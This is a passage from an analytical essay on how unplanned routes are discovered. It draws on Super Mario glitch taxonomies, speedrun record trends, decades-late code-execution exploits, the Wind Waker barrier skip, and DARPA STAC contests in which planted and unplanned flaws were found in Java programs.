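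Some of the seven categories may not be new. Forward and colleagues suggest that several closely resemble bugs in other software, and that one could be a subtype of an existing CWE entry. In the University of Bristol's *Super Mario hackers’ tricks could protect software from bugs, study finds*, Joseph Hallett, one of the researchers, said only that more general software may contain new kinds of bugs to look for.

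### From 1985 to 1996

Input-validation errors make up half of the list for *Super Mario Bros.* but only 5% of the list for *Super Mario 64*. Between the two games, time-and-state errors rose from 28% to 54%, and the code grew from about 8,000 lines to more than 600,000. Forward and colleagues suggest that Nintendo's programmers, helped by better tools, learned to avoid simple mistakes, while larger games had more interactions that could go wrong.

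The number of input-validation glitches fell from 16 to 6, although the list as a whole became more than three times longer. Time-and-state glitches rose from 9 to 62. Percentages alone wouldn't show that input-validation glitches had declined, because their share would fall if another kind became more common, even if their number stayed the same.

Both kinds of glitch became rarer relative to the size of the program. Time-and-state glitches fell from about 1.1 to 0.1 per thousand lines of code, and input-validation glitches fell much faster, from about 2 to 0.01. The comparison is rough because the first game's code is in assembly language, where each line does very little, while the last game's is mostly in C, where a line does more. For a searcher, the total matters more than the rate, and players still had far more glitches to use in *Super Mario 64*, even though it had fewer known mistakes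 per line.

Part of the change may come from the researchers, because one classified the three earlier games and another classified *Super Mario 64*. They seem to have used the categories differently. All 17 glitches in which the game checks a condition too early come from *Super Mario 64*, while all 14 that involve faulty synchronisation come from the other three games. This affects the broad groups less, since both categories belong to time and state, and a third researcher merged the results before they all agreed on them. Most of the fall in input-validation errors also occurred within the three games that one person classified, from 50% to 28% to 14%. The evidence for a rise in time-and-state errors is weaker, because they went from 28% to 41% to 39% in those games, and the further rise to 54% coincides with the change of researcher.

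Experience plausibly explains the decline in simple errors, because Toshihiko Nakago programmed all three of the earlier games. Forward and colleagues also credit a move from assembly to C, which they date to *Super Mario World*. That date is doubtful, since developers usually wrote games for its console, the Super Nintendo, in assembly. Hardware may have mattered too. Hallett points out that early consoles had so little memory that programmers had to use unusual tricks, which can lead to bugs. Four games are too few to separate these explanations.

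Nintendo was still making simple mistakes in 1996. The Cutting Room Floor's *Bugs:Super Mario 64 (Nintendo 64)*, a page on a fan wiki, quotes the code behind the backwards long jump. When Mario starts a long jump, the game multiplies his speed by 1.5 and caps the result at 48. Backward speed is negative, and the code has no limit for it. Drag normally slows Mario down during the jump, but players can cut the jump short, for example on a flight of stairs, and immediately start another. Without drag, ten jumps would raise a backward speed of 16 to more than 900.

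The programmers had included an upper limit but relied on drag instead of a lower one. They also left out the lower limit in the code for riding on a shell. The backwards long jump became the game's most famous way to build up speed, and players use it in all kinds of speedruns. In a count of glitches, it has the same weight as one that only restarts the level's music.

Nintendo also reduced some weaknesses without removing them. Mario Mayhem's *Mario Bros. 1, 2 and 3 Glitches and Tricks* reports that the wall jump works the same way in *Super Mario Bros. 3* but is harder to perform, because the game is better at keeping Mario out of walls. *Super Mario Maker 2* (2019) lets players build levels in the style of the older games but doesn't share their code. Forward and colleagues informally examined its glitches and still found odd interactions between Mario, enemies and slopes, as well as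 ways to pass through surfaces.

### Four mechanisms

A program sometimes checks a condition and acts on the result later, when the condition may no longer hold. One such glitch in *Super Mario 64* lets players finish a race against a turtle called Koopa the Quick in zero seconds. Coming close to Koopa triggers the race, but if Mario is in the air, the clock doesn't start until he lands. Ukikipedia's *In-Game Timer records*, part of a wiki about the game, explains that players triple jump near Koopa with Mario wearing a cap that lets him fly, then use a cannon to reach the finish. When he lands at the flag, the race starts and immediately ends.

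According to Ukikipedia's *Footrace with Koopa the Quick*, though, the player can't collect the star for winning this way, because Koopa becomes inactive when Mario reaches the flagpole. A similar glitch involving a rabbit called MIPS is more useful. While Mario is holding the rabbit, the game checks that he is within bounds. When he puts it down with his back to a wall, the game moves him a few pixels backwards and doesn't check again. This can push him through a door into an area he shouldn't be able to enter yet.

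The largest category, with 32 glitches across all four games, is incomplete cleanup, in which the game keeps information it should have cleared. If a hammer kills Mario while he is climbing a vine in level 5-2 of *Super Mario Bros.*, he restarts the level climbing a vine that isn't there. In *Super Mario Bros. 3*, a player who uses a magic whistle to leave a boat can then walk on the sea, apparently because the game still has Mario marked as able to cross water.

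Out-of-date information can also open a shortcut. TASVideos, a site about tool-assisted speedruns, describes how *Super Mario Bros.* stores only one destination at a time for all the pipes and vines on the screen. The game replaces this destination when the screen has scrolled far enough, because the programmers used the screen's position as a stand-in for Mario's. In level 4-2, a hidden vine leads to a "warp room", from which players can skip ahead. Players found ways to move Mario farther right on the screen without scrolling it, so that he reaches the next pipe while the vine's destination is still in memory. The pipe then takes him to the warp room.

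The "wall moonwalk", also in *Super Mario Bros.*, exploits a safeguard. Mario can end up slightly inside a wall, so the game has a mechanism to push him out. According to TASVideos, it pushes him opposite to the direction the player is steering. This works if the player is steering into the wall, as people normally do when they hit one, but if they steer away from it, the game pushes Mario further in. By turning Mario round at the right moment, speedrunners can make the game push him all the way through and skip whole sections. Without this mechanism, Mario might have got stuck in the wall, but the game would not have carried him to the other side.

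Only three of the 237 glitches belong to this category. Nine others involve a limit on how many objects the game can have loaded at once. If every slot is full, a new enemy or barrier may fail to appear, and speedrunners can use this to get through the place it would have guarded. Forward and colleagues contrast this with most other software, which slows down or runs out of resources when it reaches such a limit.

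Games continue in these strange states because players would lose their progress in a crash. Chris Lewis, a software engineer at the University of California, Santa Cruz, proposed going further with a program called Zenet, which monitors a game during play and fixes problems using rules written by the designer. In *Fixing Glitchy Games*, Hesterman gives the example of *Medal of Honor* (2010), in which a computer-controlled soldier could get stuck in a bush and never arrive to help the player open a gate. Zenet would open the gate after a set time, with or without the soldier. That would help ordinary players, but a speedrunner might trap the soldier on purpose if waiting for the gate were quicker than playing the scene properly.

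The fourth mechanism, correct but surprising behaviour, accounts for 14 glitches. In these cases, the game seems to do what its programmers intended, but the result is odd. Some levels of *Super Mario Bros. 3* scroll by themselves, and a player who runs ahead and enters a pipe too early dies. In *Super Mario 64*, destroying the fire of the boss Bowser can produce unlimited coins.

These are the study's closest match to overlooked routes, where the rules are right but the designer misses a consequence. They make up 6% of the glitches, which suggests most of the others are defects. However, a glitch list probably understates how many consequences designers overlook, because players list things that look broken. The flying beds in *Echoes of Wisdom* could easily pass for clever play and never be listed.

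Lewis attributed many bugs in newer games to parts that each work properly but combine in a way the programmer didn't anticipate. Game developers gave a similar explanation in *We'll Fix It in Post* (Truelove, de Almeida and Ahmed, 2021). One said that testing every action might be feasible, but that testing every sequence of actions in every context is usually impossible. A game with ten possible actions has ten billion possible sequences of ten actions. Another developer said that bugs return when a fix deals only with the particular combination of features that caused the problem.

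### How other catalogues compare

Wilma Alice Bainbridge and William Sims Bainbridge had studied far more games in 2007, in much less depth. According to Forward and colleagues, the Bainbridges collected 751 glitches from 155 games, or about five per game, compared with 59 per game in the Mario study. They assigned a cause to 580 of the glitches, using ten codes in three categories. One of the codes was "bad code", so readers can't tell from the results which glitches came from a missing check and which from a failure to clean up.

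*What went wrong* (Lewis, Whitehead and Wardrip-Fruin, 2010) sorts bugs into 11 types by how they appear in the game, without trying to identify their causes. It draws mainly on gameplay videos and articles about players' complaints.

Forward and colleagues think two classes of glitch recur in all three studies. In one, objects or players end up where they shouldn't be. The three studies used different games and methods, so this class probably isn't peculiar to Mario. But it groups glitches by their result, and the same result can have different causes. The wall moonwalk and the climb onto the castle roof both put Mario somewhere he shouldn't be, but the moonwalk comes from a faulty correction and the climb from a badly drawn boundary.

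The other recurring class, strange responses to unusual situations, seems to match less closely across the catalogues. Bainbridge and Bainbridge's version concerns players who enter bizarre series of inputs, while Lewis and colleagues called theirs "artificial stupidity". Truelove and colleagues adapted the same 11 types, and their corresponding category covers computer-controlled characters that don't behave as intended.

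Truelove and colleagues instead used the notes that developers publish when they update a game. They examined 12,122 bug fixes from 723 updates to 30 popular games and expanded the 11 types to 20. The most common fixes were for incorrect information, faulty graphics and problems with the actions players can perform. "Exploits", in which players gain an unfair benefit through behaviour the developers didn't intend, were among the three rarest types.

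They also found that crashes were the type most often fixed in urgent updates, with 38% of crash fixes released that way, and that exploits came last. Yet in a survey of 47 game developers, exploits were among the three types that most often drew strong agreement that they badly harm a game. The researchers could not explain the difference. Developers may leave exploits for the next regular update because an exploit doesn't stop anyone else from playing, at least in a single-player game.

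The mix of mistakes in a catalogue therefore depends heavily on who compiles it. Developers fix many wrong labels and missing textures that would never interest a speedrunner. Players can't list faults they don't notice, which is why Truelove and colleagues criticised the taxonomy based on videos and complaints. The finding that 45% of known Mario glitches are time-and-state errors covers only glitches that fans chose to document, so it isn't a reliable estimate for all the mistakes in those games.

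### Obstacles that nobody got past

The Mario study has other limits. The researchers worked from what each glitch looks like on screen, although other people have reconstructed the code of *Super Mario 64*. Some of the causes they give are therefore educated guesses. They are particularly wary of their category for badly handled exceptional conditions, which contains 29 glitches and may include errors they would have placed elsewhere if they had read the code. All four games are also famous products of one company. Many people have searched them for glitches, which helps a study like this, but such a narrow sample is a poor guide to games in general.

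Many of the 237 glitches aren't unplanned routes. Some are bad for the player, such as dying in a pipe, losing the game with 128 lives, or facing an invisible enemy. Forward and colleagues didn't record which glitches help a player get past an obstacle, so we can't tell from their total how often guards failed.

An even larger gap is that glitch lists don't count the obstacles that players failed to get past. The study found 20 badly drawn boundaries across four games. Assuming each is a separate boundary that players crossed, the list would look the same whether the designers got 90% of 200 boundaries right or 99.9% of 20,000.

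Forward and colleagues report no glitches in security features because, they explain, these games had no copy protection or other security features in their software to break. Without that explanation, the zero could be misread as a sign that Nintendo's security was excellent.

A better record would list each obstacle and how far searchers had got with it. Ukikipedia's page about the race with Koopa does this by giving the fewest presses of the A button, which makes Mario jump, that anyone has needed to collect the star. For this star, the figure is zero. If players keep this figure for every star and one stays above zero after years of effort, the record shows an obstacle that has held so far, which a list of glitches would leave out.

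## How long unplanned routes stay hidden

Glitch lists rarely show how long players took to find each glitch. World records have dates, so they show roughly how quickly searchers exhaust the easy improvements and how often they find a large one late.

### How records shrink

Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, studied 1,731 world records from Speedrun.com. They took every category with at least 50 records from the site's 100 most popular games, which gave them 25 categories. In these, the typical improvement shrinks as a power of the number of records so far. If R(t) is the t-th record in a category, then

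log(R(t) / R(t+1)) = e^α × t^β

The logarithm is natural, α sets the size of the first improvement, and β sets how fast later ones shrink. The averages across categories are α = −2.03 and β = −1.30. Since e^−2.03 is about 0.131, the first improvement typically cuts the record by about 12%. For the tenth, 0.131 × 10^−1.30 is about 0.0066, a cut of about 0.7%. The fiftieth cuts about 0.08%. If the record stands at one hour before each of these improvements, the first saves about seven minutes, the tenth about 24 seconds and the fiftieth about three seconds.

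Erdil and Sevilla estimated these averages from only the first ten records in each category, so the figure for the fiftieth improvement is an extrapolation. When they used the first 50 records, they got α = −2.48 and β = −0.93, and the improvements shrink more slowly:

| Improvement | Estimate from first 10 records | Estimate from first 50 records |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12% | 8% |
| Tenth | 0.7% | 1% |
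| Fiftieth | 0.08% | 0.2% |

The difference affects whether records have a lower limit. If β is below −1, the improvements shrink so fast that their total is limited. With the first pair of averages, a record would level off at about 60% of its original time. If β is −1 or higher, the formula eventually takes the record to zero, which is impossible, so it must fail at some point. The estimate from 50 records is so close to −1 that Erdil and Sevilla couldn't tell whether the typical game's records are approaching a limit.

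Individual improvements also vary widely in size. About 95% of them should fall between one-seventh and seven times the typical size, so where the formula gives 1%, an improvement anywhere from 0.14% to 7% would be unsurprising.

The formula still predicts the next record better than assuming it will be no faster than the last. Over 1,481 later improvements, it reduced the average error from 0.77% to 0.59%. On a measure that gives extra weight to large misses, the error fell only from 3.33% to 3.20%. A few very large improvements dominate that measure, and none of the models Erdil and Sevilla tried predicted them well.

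### Breaks in the trend

In a few of the 25 categories, a record that had been falling slowly suddenly began to fall quickly. No category clearly showed more than one such break. Erdil and Sevilla's formula doesn't predict these breaks. The more complicated models they tried did no better than the simple one, and they had too few examples to test a theory of when breaks occur.

Breaks are probably more common than this suggests. The study included only categories with at least 50 records, which favours games with a long series of small gains. Communities also tend to give a drastic new glitch its own category, so the old category's records continue without showing a break.

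In an earlier study of 22 categories, *Analysis of World Records in Speedrunning*, Sevilla (2021) presumed that the breaks came from sudden discoveries, but the data contain only times and dates. A reader pointed out that a player can set a record either by finding a shortcut or by making fewer mistakes on the same route, and the time alone doesn't show which happened. The reader suggested studying tool-assisted runs instead, because software executes those perfectly, and Sevilla agreed. In *On the Records*, Santa Fe Institute Postdocs (2017) similarly concluded that record times alone can hide much of the process that produces them in elite marathon running.

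Sevilla also found that the date predicted the record poorly and that the number of earlier records predicted it much better. This is probably because the number of records partly reflects how many attempts people have made.

The timing of records also shows that searchers do more than repeat the same attempt. If players made independent attempts of constant quality at a steady rate, each record would take longer to beat than the last. A record in the top 10% of attempts would take ten tries to beat on average, and the new record would be in about the top 5% and take 20. Erdil and Sevilla prove that the wait for each new record would grow by a factor of about 2.7 in the long run. In the real data, the waits stay roughly constant or grow slowly, so either the number of attempts increases very quickly or the attempts get better. A search model with a fixed chance of success per attempt will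 therefore underestimate what a community can find later.

### A crash in *The Lost Levels*

On 13 March 2025 a casual player known as Luigi's Sidekick posted clips of *The Lost Levels*, the 1986 Japanese sequel to *Super Mario Bros.*, including one in which the game crashes in the final level. According to GamesRadar+'s *Super Mario Bros 2 player crashes the game, casually posts the clip*, speedrunners later noticed the video and realised that the crash might let them run their own code.

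A player called Simplistic6502 came across the post on 28 March and investigated the cause, according to *Submission #9613* (alexyweb, threecreepio and colleagues, 2025). On 1 April the group submitted a complete tool-assisted run that used the crash to jump to the ending. The defect had been in the game for almost 39 years, but players turned it into a finished route four days after someone who understood the code saw it.

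The game tracks its enemies in a short list of slots. A long firebar, a rotating chain of fireballs, takes up two. If only one is free, the game searches past the end of the list for another and writes to the first byte that contains a zero. This is an out-of-bounds write, because the byte belongs to something other than the list.

The first time, the write lands in an unused byte and does no harm, but the second time it can land on the number that identifies the type of enemy in a slot, since a green Koopa, a type of turtle, has the number zero. The game uses this number to look up the code that moves the enemy. No enemy has the new number, so the lookup sends the processor to an address never meant to hold code. That address happens to be close to where the game stores controller button presses. The processor reads the button presses as instructions, and the right ones start the ending.

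Players know how to do this only in the last level, so it saves little time. HappyLee, web2000 and colleagues (2026) report in *Submission #10211* that their improved version is 19.25 seconds faster than the fastest ordinary tool-assisted run, in a game that takes more than seven minutes.

### The same defect in the original game

*Super Mario Bros.* has the same mistake in its code. In the April 2025 submission, alexyweb and colleagues stated that it was harmless there, because no level arranged its enemies in a way that would produce an enemy with an invalid number. One of them, threecreepio, looked into it anyway, despite being "confident that it was of course not possible".

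From April to October, threecreepio tried every combination of enemies the game would produce, and kept giving up. The most promising place was the Minus World, a glitched area where the disk version of the game reads part of its own program as a list of enemies. It contained plenty of Bowsers, which take up two slots each, like the firebar, but the player couldn't get enough other enemies into position. One goomba would have been enough if it could have walked right.

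On Christmas Day 2025 a small group started a chat about the problem. Then threecreepio, while talking with fellow speedrunner Kosmic, remembered that goombas turn into Buzzy Beetles once a player has finished the game. These beetles turn to face the player when they land, so Mario can stand to the right and draw one into place.

In *The Lost Levels*, filling the last slot had led to the controller data, but here it still didn't. There was no green Koopa to overwrite, so the game overwrote a number describing what Mario is doing, and the processor jumped to the graphics chip. threecreepio thought this was probably useless. But the programmer OnehundredthCoin had recently studied what the processor reads from that chip, for tests to make emulators (programs that imitate a console) more accurate. OnehundredthCoin worked out that the height of a nearby squid could determine a single instruction.

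One instruction could change one byte of the game's program, but most of the available changes did nothing useful. Simplistic6502 then noticed that playing as Luigi would shift some of these changes by one byte, and one of the resulting changes broke the code for power-ups. After a reset, a mushroom rising out of a block makes the game run the players' button presses as instructions. The group published its run in spring 2026, about 40 years after the game came out.

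The 2025 statement may have been literally correct. The 2026 run reaches the same goal by corrupting Mario's state, without ever creating an enemy with an invalid number, so alexyweb and colleagues had ruled out only the route they knew about.

The exploit needs the Famicom Disk System, a disk drive for the Japanese version of the console, or an emulator of it. The drive loads the game into writable memory, while a cartridge's program is read-only. To get the same control over the cartridge version, a player has to swap cartridges while the console is on, which speedrunning rules normally forbid. Even with the disk drive, the trick depends on tiny timing differences that vary between consoles and each time the player turns one on. The group got it to work on real hardware at least three times, but some consoles have an older graphics chip that makes it impossible.

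It is also slower than playing normally, because the player has to finish the game once, collect the right enemies in the Minus World and then reset. HotHardware's *New Super Mario Bros Ace Trick Discovered After 40 Years* gives 5 minutes 15 seconds for the shortest route. Guinness World Records' *Fastest completion of Super Mario Bros. (Any%)* lists the ordinary human record, set by LeKukie on 3 June 2026, as 4 minutes 54.365 seconds, which is about 21 seconds faster.

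That record beat the previous one by three frames, or about a twentieth of a second. Players learned to make the game do practically anything that same year, but someone looking only at record times would have thought there was almost nothing left to find. Kosmic said in Time Extension's *It's A Glitch That Makes Anything Possible* that the point was "more so about the achievement of making it possible and solving it".

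### From tool-assisted runs to human play

*Super Mario World* (1990) shows how people can learn to perform a route first carried out with software. Masterjun's *Submission #4156*, from January 2014, presented a tool-assisted run that took control of the game within two minutes. The game stores the positions of moving objects as numbers, and Masterjun arranged the objects so that these numbers would work as instructions. A glitch involving the item in the mouth of Yoshi, Mario's dinosaur, then made the processor run them.

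A player called Jeffw356 later used a similar method to jump to the credits on an emulator. Hackaday's *Reprogramming Super Mario World from Inside* (2015) reported that SethBling repeated it by hand on a real console in January 2015, finishing in 5:59.6. In 2018 SethBling used a new variation to finish in under 55 seconds. According to Kotaku Australia, people had once thought the jump nearly impossible for a human. The current record in Guinness World Records' *Fastest completion of Super Mario World (0 Exit)* is 41.022 seconds, set by FURiOUS in June 2020.

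That record has stood for more than six years, but players have kept searching. In February 2026 a player called oddboo posted a new way to take control of the game in TASVideos' *User Files for Super Mario World*, and thought it was probably the fastest yet. It is unclear whether people can learn to perform it, and the human record will not change until someone does.

Tool-assisted players find unplanned routes partly because they notice details that nobody sees at normal speed. According to Cook and colleagues, a trick that only software can perform may later become possible for humans, either because players become more skilled or because someone finds an easier way to trigger it.

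The Flagpole Glitch in *Super Mario Bros.* is an example of the second. If Mario grabs the flagpole at the end of a level while he is inside the block beneath it, the game skips the flag's descent. Players discovered the trick while improving a tool-assisted run. Motherboard reports that it saves roughly 1.3 seconds, but that speedrunners gave up on it because they considered it too hard or impossible for a human.

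The main difficulty was that the trick depends on information the screen doesn't show. The game records Mario's position in fractions of a pixel, and the trick works only with certain fractions. A player who simply runs and jumps to the flagpole in the first level arrives with the wrong ones. In late 2016 a speedrunner called Sockfolder used an emulator to work out movements that would produce the right fractions and that players already had the reflexes to perform.

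Some improvements don't appear in the record because, in most levels, the game checks whether to move on only once every 21 frames. A trick that saves ten frames may therefore save no time by itself. On some levels, for example, the Flagpole Glitch works but doesn't change the final time.

Experts also underestimated how fast people would get. When Kosmic set a record of 4:56.462, the previous record-holder, Darbian, estimated that the best possible human time was about 4:55.5, based on what players then knew. LeKukie's record is more than a second faster than that estimate, and only six frames behind the best tool-assisted run.

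### The *Wind Waker* barrier

In *The Legend of Zelda: The Wind Waker* (2002), a magical barrier blocks the bridge to the last part of the game until the player has completed a long list of other tasks. Speedrunners had been looking for a way past it for about five years by August 2016, when Kotaku's *Wind Waker Speedrunner Finds Glitch People Thought Was Impossible* described the search. They had theories about how they might get through, and a bounty of at least $800 for anyone who did.

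That month a runner called Girtana1 posted a video showing the hero, Link, on the far side of the barrier, but not how he got there. Girtana1 took it down because the community had seen so many fakes. Another runner, LinkOscuro, then got through on video in the 2013 high-definition remake, with some luck and a new glitch that builds up enormous speed, but nobody could repeat it reliably.

About eight months later, in April 2017, Girtana1 got through again while running software that recorded every controller input. Kotaku's *One Glitch Just Completely Changed Wind Waker HD Speedrunning* reports that other runners used this recording to work out a fairly consistent method, in which Link lines up with a nearby wall and slides into the barrier at high speed. A runner used the method in a record attempt that same night.

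Even after the first success, speedrunners had trouble judging how much time the route would save. In 2016 it seemed likely to save about five minutes, and one of them called it "really underwhelming". The record was about three hours when they learned to repeat the route in April 2017. By July the record was under an hour and a half, according to Zelda Dungeon's *A New Speedrunning Record Has Been Set in the Wind Waker HD* (2017). It fell below one hour in 2018.

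This is a clear break in the trend. If each new record had cut 1% from the one before, halving the time would have taken 69 records. The barrier skip helped by removing the long treasure hunt in the middle of the game, but runners had also learned a much faster way to swim.

The method didn't work in the original GameCube version, which lacks the glitch that makes Link move so fast. In 2019 players found a different way past the same barrier. Kotaku Australia explains that a new trick gives Link unlimited arrows, and firing enough of them makes the game remove other objects to free up memory. The arrows remain when Link goes outside, so the barrier never appears and he can walk across the bridge.

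A thicker barrier would have stopped the sliding method but not the arrows. The remake also shows that a new edition can introduce an unplanned route that the old one lacked. Players kept finding new routes in the original too, and in November 2024 glitches discovered that year helped its record overtake the remake's for the first time in eight years, according to GamesRadar+'s *After a tough eight year battle a series of new glitches*.

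### Accident, shared tools and related games

These are the approximate times from release to the first known demonstration:

| Route | Released | Demonstrated | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier in *The Wind Waker HD* | 2013 | 2016 | 3 |
| Barrier in the original *Wind Waker* | 2002 | 2019 | 17 |
| Code execution in *Super Mario World* | 1990 | by 2014 | 23 |
| Code execution in *The Lost Levels* | 1986 | 2025 | 39 |
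| Code execution in *Super Mario Bros.* | 1985 | 2026 | 40 |

The times in the table are a poor guide to the average. People write about these routes because they were spectacular and mostly found late, so the table leaves out the many tricks that players found in the first few weeks. It also leaves out every route that nobody has found yet, which have been hidden longest. The three-year figure for the *Wind Waker* remake is also misleading, because players had started working on the barrier before the remake came out.

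Accident played a part in several of these cases, but the search was rarely random. Other people may well have crashed *The Lost Levels* in the same way over four decades and restarted it. In 2025 the player could easily post a clip, and it reached someone who could read the game's code. Girtana1's second passage through the barrier was much more useful than the first because it left a recording of the inputs.

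The tools also came from people with other aims. OnehundredthCoin had been trying to build a better emulator and heard about the problem by chance, when Kosmic said on a livestream that code execution was extremely close but not possible. To estimate how long a guard will last, a designer would therefore have to foresee progress in fields unrelated to breaking it.

Games that share code often share defects, and glitch hunters try tricks that have worked in other games. Players soon carried the exploit from *The Lost Levels* over to *All Night Nippon Super Mario Bros.*, a promotional game from 1986 whose last level is almost the same. TASVideos suggests that this took little new work, while the original *Super Mario Bros.* took another year and a very different chain of events, though knowing about the shared mistake gave the group a place to start.

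In a 2016 chat preserved on TASVideos, the tool-assisted player ais523 said that by default they assumed any game had a code-execution glitch unless it was very simple, "and possibly even then". For *Super Mario Bros.*, this general guess turned out better than the detailed 2025 analysis, which had correctly identified the faulty code, but that is only one success.

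## Security contests with planted flaws

Some security contests keep a record of what the designer intended, which seldom exists for a glitch in a game. The designer plants a flaw in a program, writes down how to exploit it, and then gives the program to contestants to break. Any working attack that isn't in the designer's notes was unplanned, so anyone who has the notes can count the unplanned attacks.

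CyberPoint International's *Complexity and Side-Channel Adversarial Integrated Defects (CASCAID)* (2019) is a contractor's account of four years of this work under the Space/Time Analysis for Cybersecurity (STAC) programme. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran STAC to develop tools that could find two kinds of flaw in Java programs. In the first, a small input makes a program use far too much time, memory or disk space. The second, a side channel, leaks a secret through the program's response times or the size of its messages.

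The contractor wrote 16 programs and planted more than 50 distinct flaws in them. Eight research groups with experimental tools and a control team with off-the-shelf ones then analysed the programs over seven rounds, each lasting from two days to about three months. A typical question was whether an attacker could fill a server's disk by sending no more than a set number of bytes.

Some questions were about versions in which the contractor had left out or repaired the flaw. The contractor believed the right answer to these questions was no, so they also tested whether it could tell when its own programs were safe.

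### What the teams found and missed

This table shows the number of flaws that CyberPoint International describes. A planted flaw counts as found if at least one team identified it, even if the team used a different input from the planned one.

| Program | Rounds | Planted | Found | Planted flaws that no team found | Unplanned flaws that teams found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GabFeed (message board) | 1–2 | 6 | 6 | None | Line breaks that each expand to 12 characters |
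| SnapBuddy (photo sharing) | 1–2 | 5 | 4 | Applying one image filter repeatedly | One claim, which the organisers couldn't reproduce |
| TextCrunchr (text analysis) | 1–2 | 5 | 5 | None | A large input split across four files |
| AirPlan (flight planning) | 3–4 | 7 | 5 | Two in the search for the shortest route | Several, including very large flight maps |
| BidPal (auctions) | 3–4 | 2 | 2 | None | A bid of zero; very long user names |
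| PowerBroker (electricity auctions) | 3–4 | 3 | 3 | None | Long auction names that fill the log |
| WithMi (chat) | 3–4 | 7 | 4 | Two in file compression; a total that overflows | Negative lengths in compressed files |
| BattleBoats (naval game) | 5–6 | 4 | 4 | None | Huge angles; numbers in scientific notation |
| BraidIt (puzzle game) | 5–6 | 4 | 4 | None | Characters outside the permitted alphabet |
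| SimpleVote (elections) | 5–6 | 5 | 4 | A ballot answer that refers to itself | Keeping a connection open to save bytes |
| Calculator | 6–7 | 4 | 3 | Input that expands when the server stores it | About ten, including deeply nested brackets |
| CyberWallet (banking) | 7 | 2 | 2 | None | None |
| InAndOut (pizza orders) | 7 | 4 | 2 | A leak that combines time and size; a secret topping that jumps the queue | Collecting a pizza with an altered confirmation number |
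| LitMedia (reading) | 7 | 0 | 0 | None | Two ways to use up memory |
| Roulette | 7 | 3 | 2 | A leak in the encryption | None |
| Suspicion (spy game) | 7 | 3 | 2 | A leak in the encryption | Excessive memory use |
| Total | | 64 | 52 | 12 | |

The total of 64 includes a few flaws that the contractor reused in more than one program. Together, the teams found 52, but many of these were each found by only one or two teams. For instance, the control team was the only team to find one of the flaws in BraidIt.

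Teams found confirmed unplanned flaws in 13 of the 16 programs. The designers specialised in these kinds of flaw, yet they kept adding others by accident. They called unintended vulnerabilities their "greatest enemy". The rate would probably differ for ordinary software, because the contractor deliberately made its programs complicated to test the teams' tools.

### Suspicion

Suspicion is a networked party game. One player is a spy, and the others know a secret location that the spy tries to work out from their questions and answers. CyberPoint International planted three flaws in the game.

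The first concerns disk space. Messages travel in Morse code, with each run of identical symbols compressed to one symbol and a count. The receiving program expands each message onto its disk, and a guard adds up the bytes to stop the expansion before there are too many. However, if the guard's total passes 2,147,483,647, it wraps round to a negative number, which is well under the limit, so the guard doesn't stop the expansion. The planned attack was to send counts large enough to make this happen.

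All seven teams in that round got past the guard, but they did it by sending a negative count. The contractor had seen this before in WithMi, where it had planted the same overflow. A negative count there wrote nothing to the disk but reduced the guard's total, which left room to write more. No team found the WithMi overflow, so the contractor reused it in Suspicion, where negative counts worked again.

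The same input from the teams also used up the program's memory, which the contractor hadn't planned. The contractor's own attack wouldn't have done this, because Java would have stopped with an error when the program tried to create an oversized array.

"All seven" overstates the agreement, because the teams gave only three independent answers. Five of them worked together on one in the last round, and the other two came from the control team and the University of Utah.

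The second planted flaw leaks the secret location, one of 26 on a list. The first three answers from the player who started the game are each 1,002, 1,003 or 1,004 bytes long, and these lengths stand for the base-three digits 0, 1 and 2. For example, lengths of 1,003, 1,002 and 1,004 give the digits 1, 0 and 2, so the location is number 1 × 9 + 0 × 3 + 2 = 11 on the list.

The control team and some of the collaborating teams noticed this leak in the code. But when they ran the game, the encrypted messages on the network were all the same size, so they decided the leak was harmless. They forgot that the spy is a player, and so receives the messages and can measure them after decryption. Only Utah answered correctly, and the contractor suspects this was because Utah never looked at the network traffic.

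The third flaw is in the encryption. Suspicion encrypts messages in blocks of 16 bytes and fills the last block with padding, but it doesn't add a code that would reveal tampering. The program rejects an altered message slightly sooner when the padding is wrong than when it is right. An attacker who resends altered copies and times the replies can gradually work out the original message, including the game's password.

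This attack had already been published, but no team found it. They had concentrated on the code that directly handles the password. The collaborating teams briefly considered the encryption, but examined only the part that exchanges keys. Within the same small program, the designers were ahead of the searchers on this flaw but behind them on another.

### Inputs, costs and repairs

Many of the unplanned flaws came from assumptions about what a user would type. BattleBoats, a game in which players aim a cannon, reduced angles above 360 degrees by repeatedly subtracting 360, so a huge angle made the program run for a long time. Two teams also got round the limit on input size by entering a speed of 1e−500000, which is only nine characters long but forced the program to handle a number with half a million decimal places.

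Other mistakes were about how much data an attack needed. One question on SimpleVote allowed an attacker to send up to 4,000 bytes. CyberPoint International knew of an attack that required eight registration keys, at 510 bytes each, and 462 bytes to log in. It considered the program safe because the total was 4,542 bytes. But the 510 bytes for each key included setting up a new secure connection, and teams got under the limit by keeping one connection open.

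The contractor had even more trouble with encryption keys. Its timing attack on one routine needed nearly 62,000 operations. A published attack on a similar routine needed only 300, although it was measured on a smart card, where timings are less noisy. The contractor didn't realise until it read the teams' answers that it couldn't rule out an attack that needed fewer operations than its own.

Repairs were unreliable too. In BraidIt, one attack needed a 52-letter word, so the contractor limited words to 50 letters. The control team still got through because the program made a mistake in counting capital and small letters. Another team got past the same repair with characters that the game should have rejected. In PowerBroker, the contractor shortened the long auction names that had been filling up the log, but missed one of the places where the program wrote them, and three teams found it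 in the next round.

Some flaws came from a protective measure. The contractor didn't want teams to find a planted flaw by comparing two versions of a program, so its software inserted random differences, including small extra loops. In Calculator, some of these loops were in the code for multiplication and subtraction. Each one wasted very little time, but an attacker could enter a long expression that ran them many times.

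The designers also planted a flaw that didn't work. They meant SimpleVote to leak the number identifying a voter's registration key, but a bug let several keys share a number, which made the leak useless. One of the teams worked this out before the designers did. This is the only planted flaw missing from the table.

### How the scoring mattered

Teams needed only one flaw to answer a question, so a team that found an easy unplanned flaw could submit it and move on without looking for the planted one. This happened in at least six of the 12 cases where nobody found the planted flaw. Those six cases are therefore weak evidence about how well the designers had hidden it.

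The rule also lowered the count of unplanned flaws, because a team had no reason to look for a second. CyberPoint International knew of one unplanned flaw that nobody reported. From the third round on, several of its programs used a file-upload library that would hang if a request's stated length was greater than its actual length.

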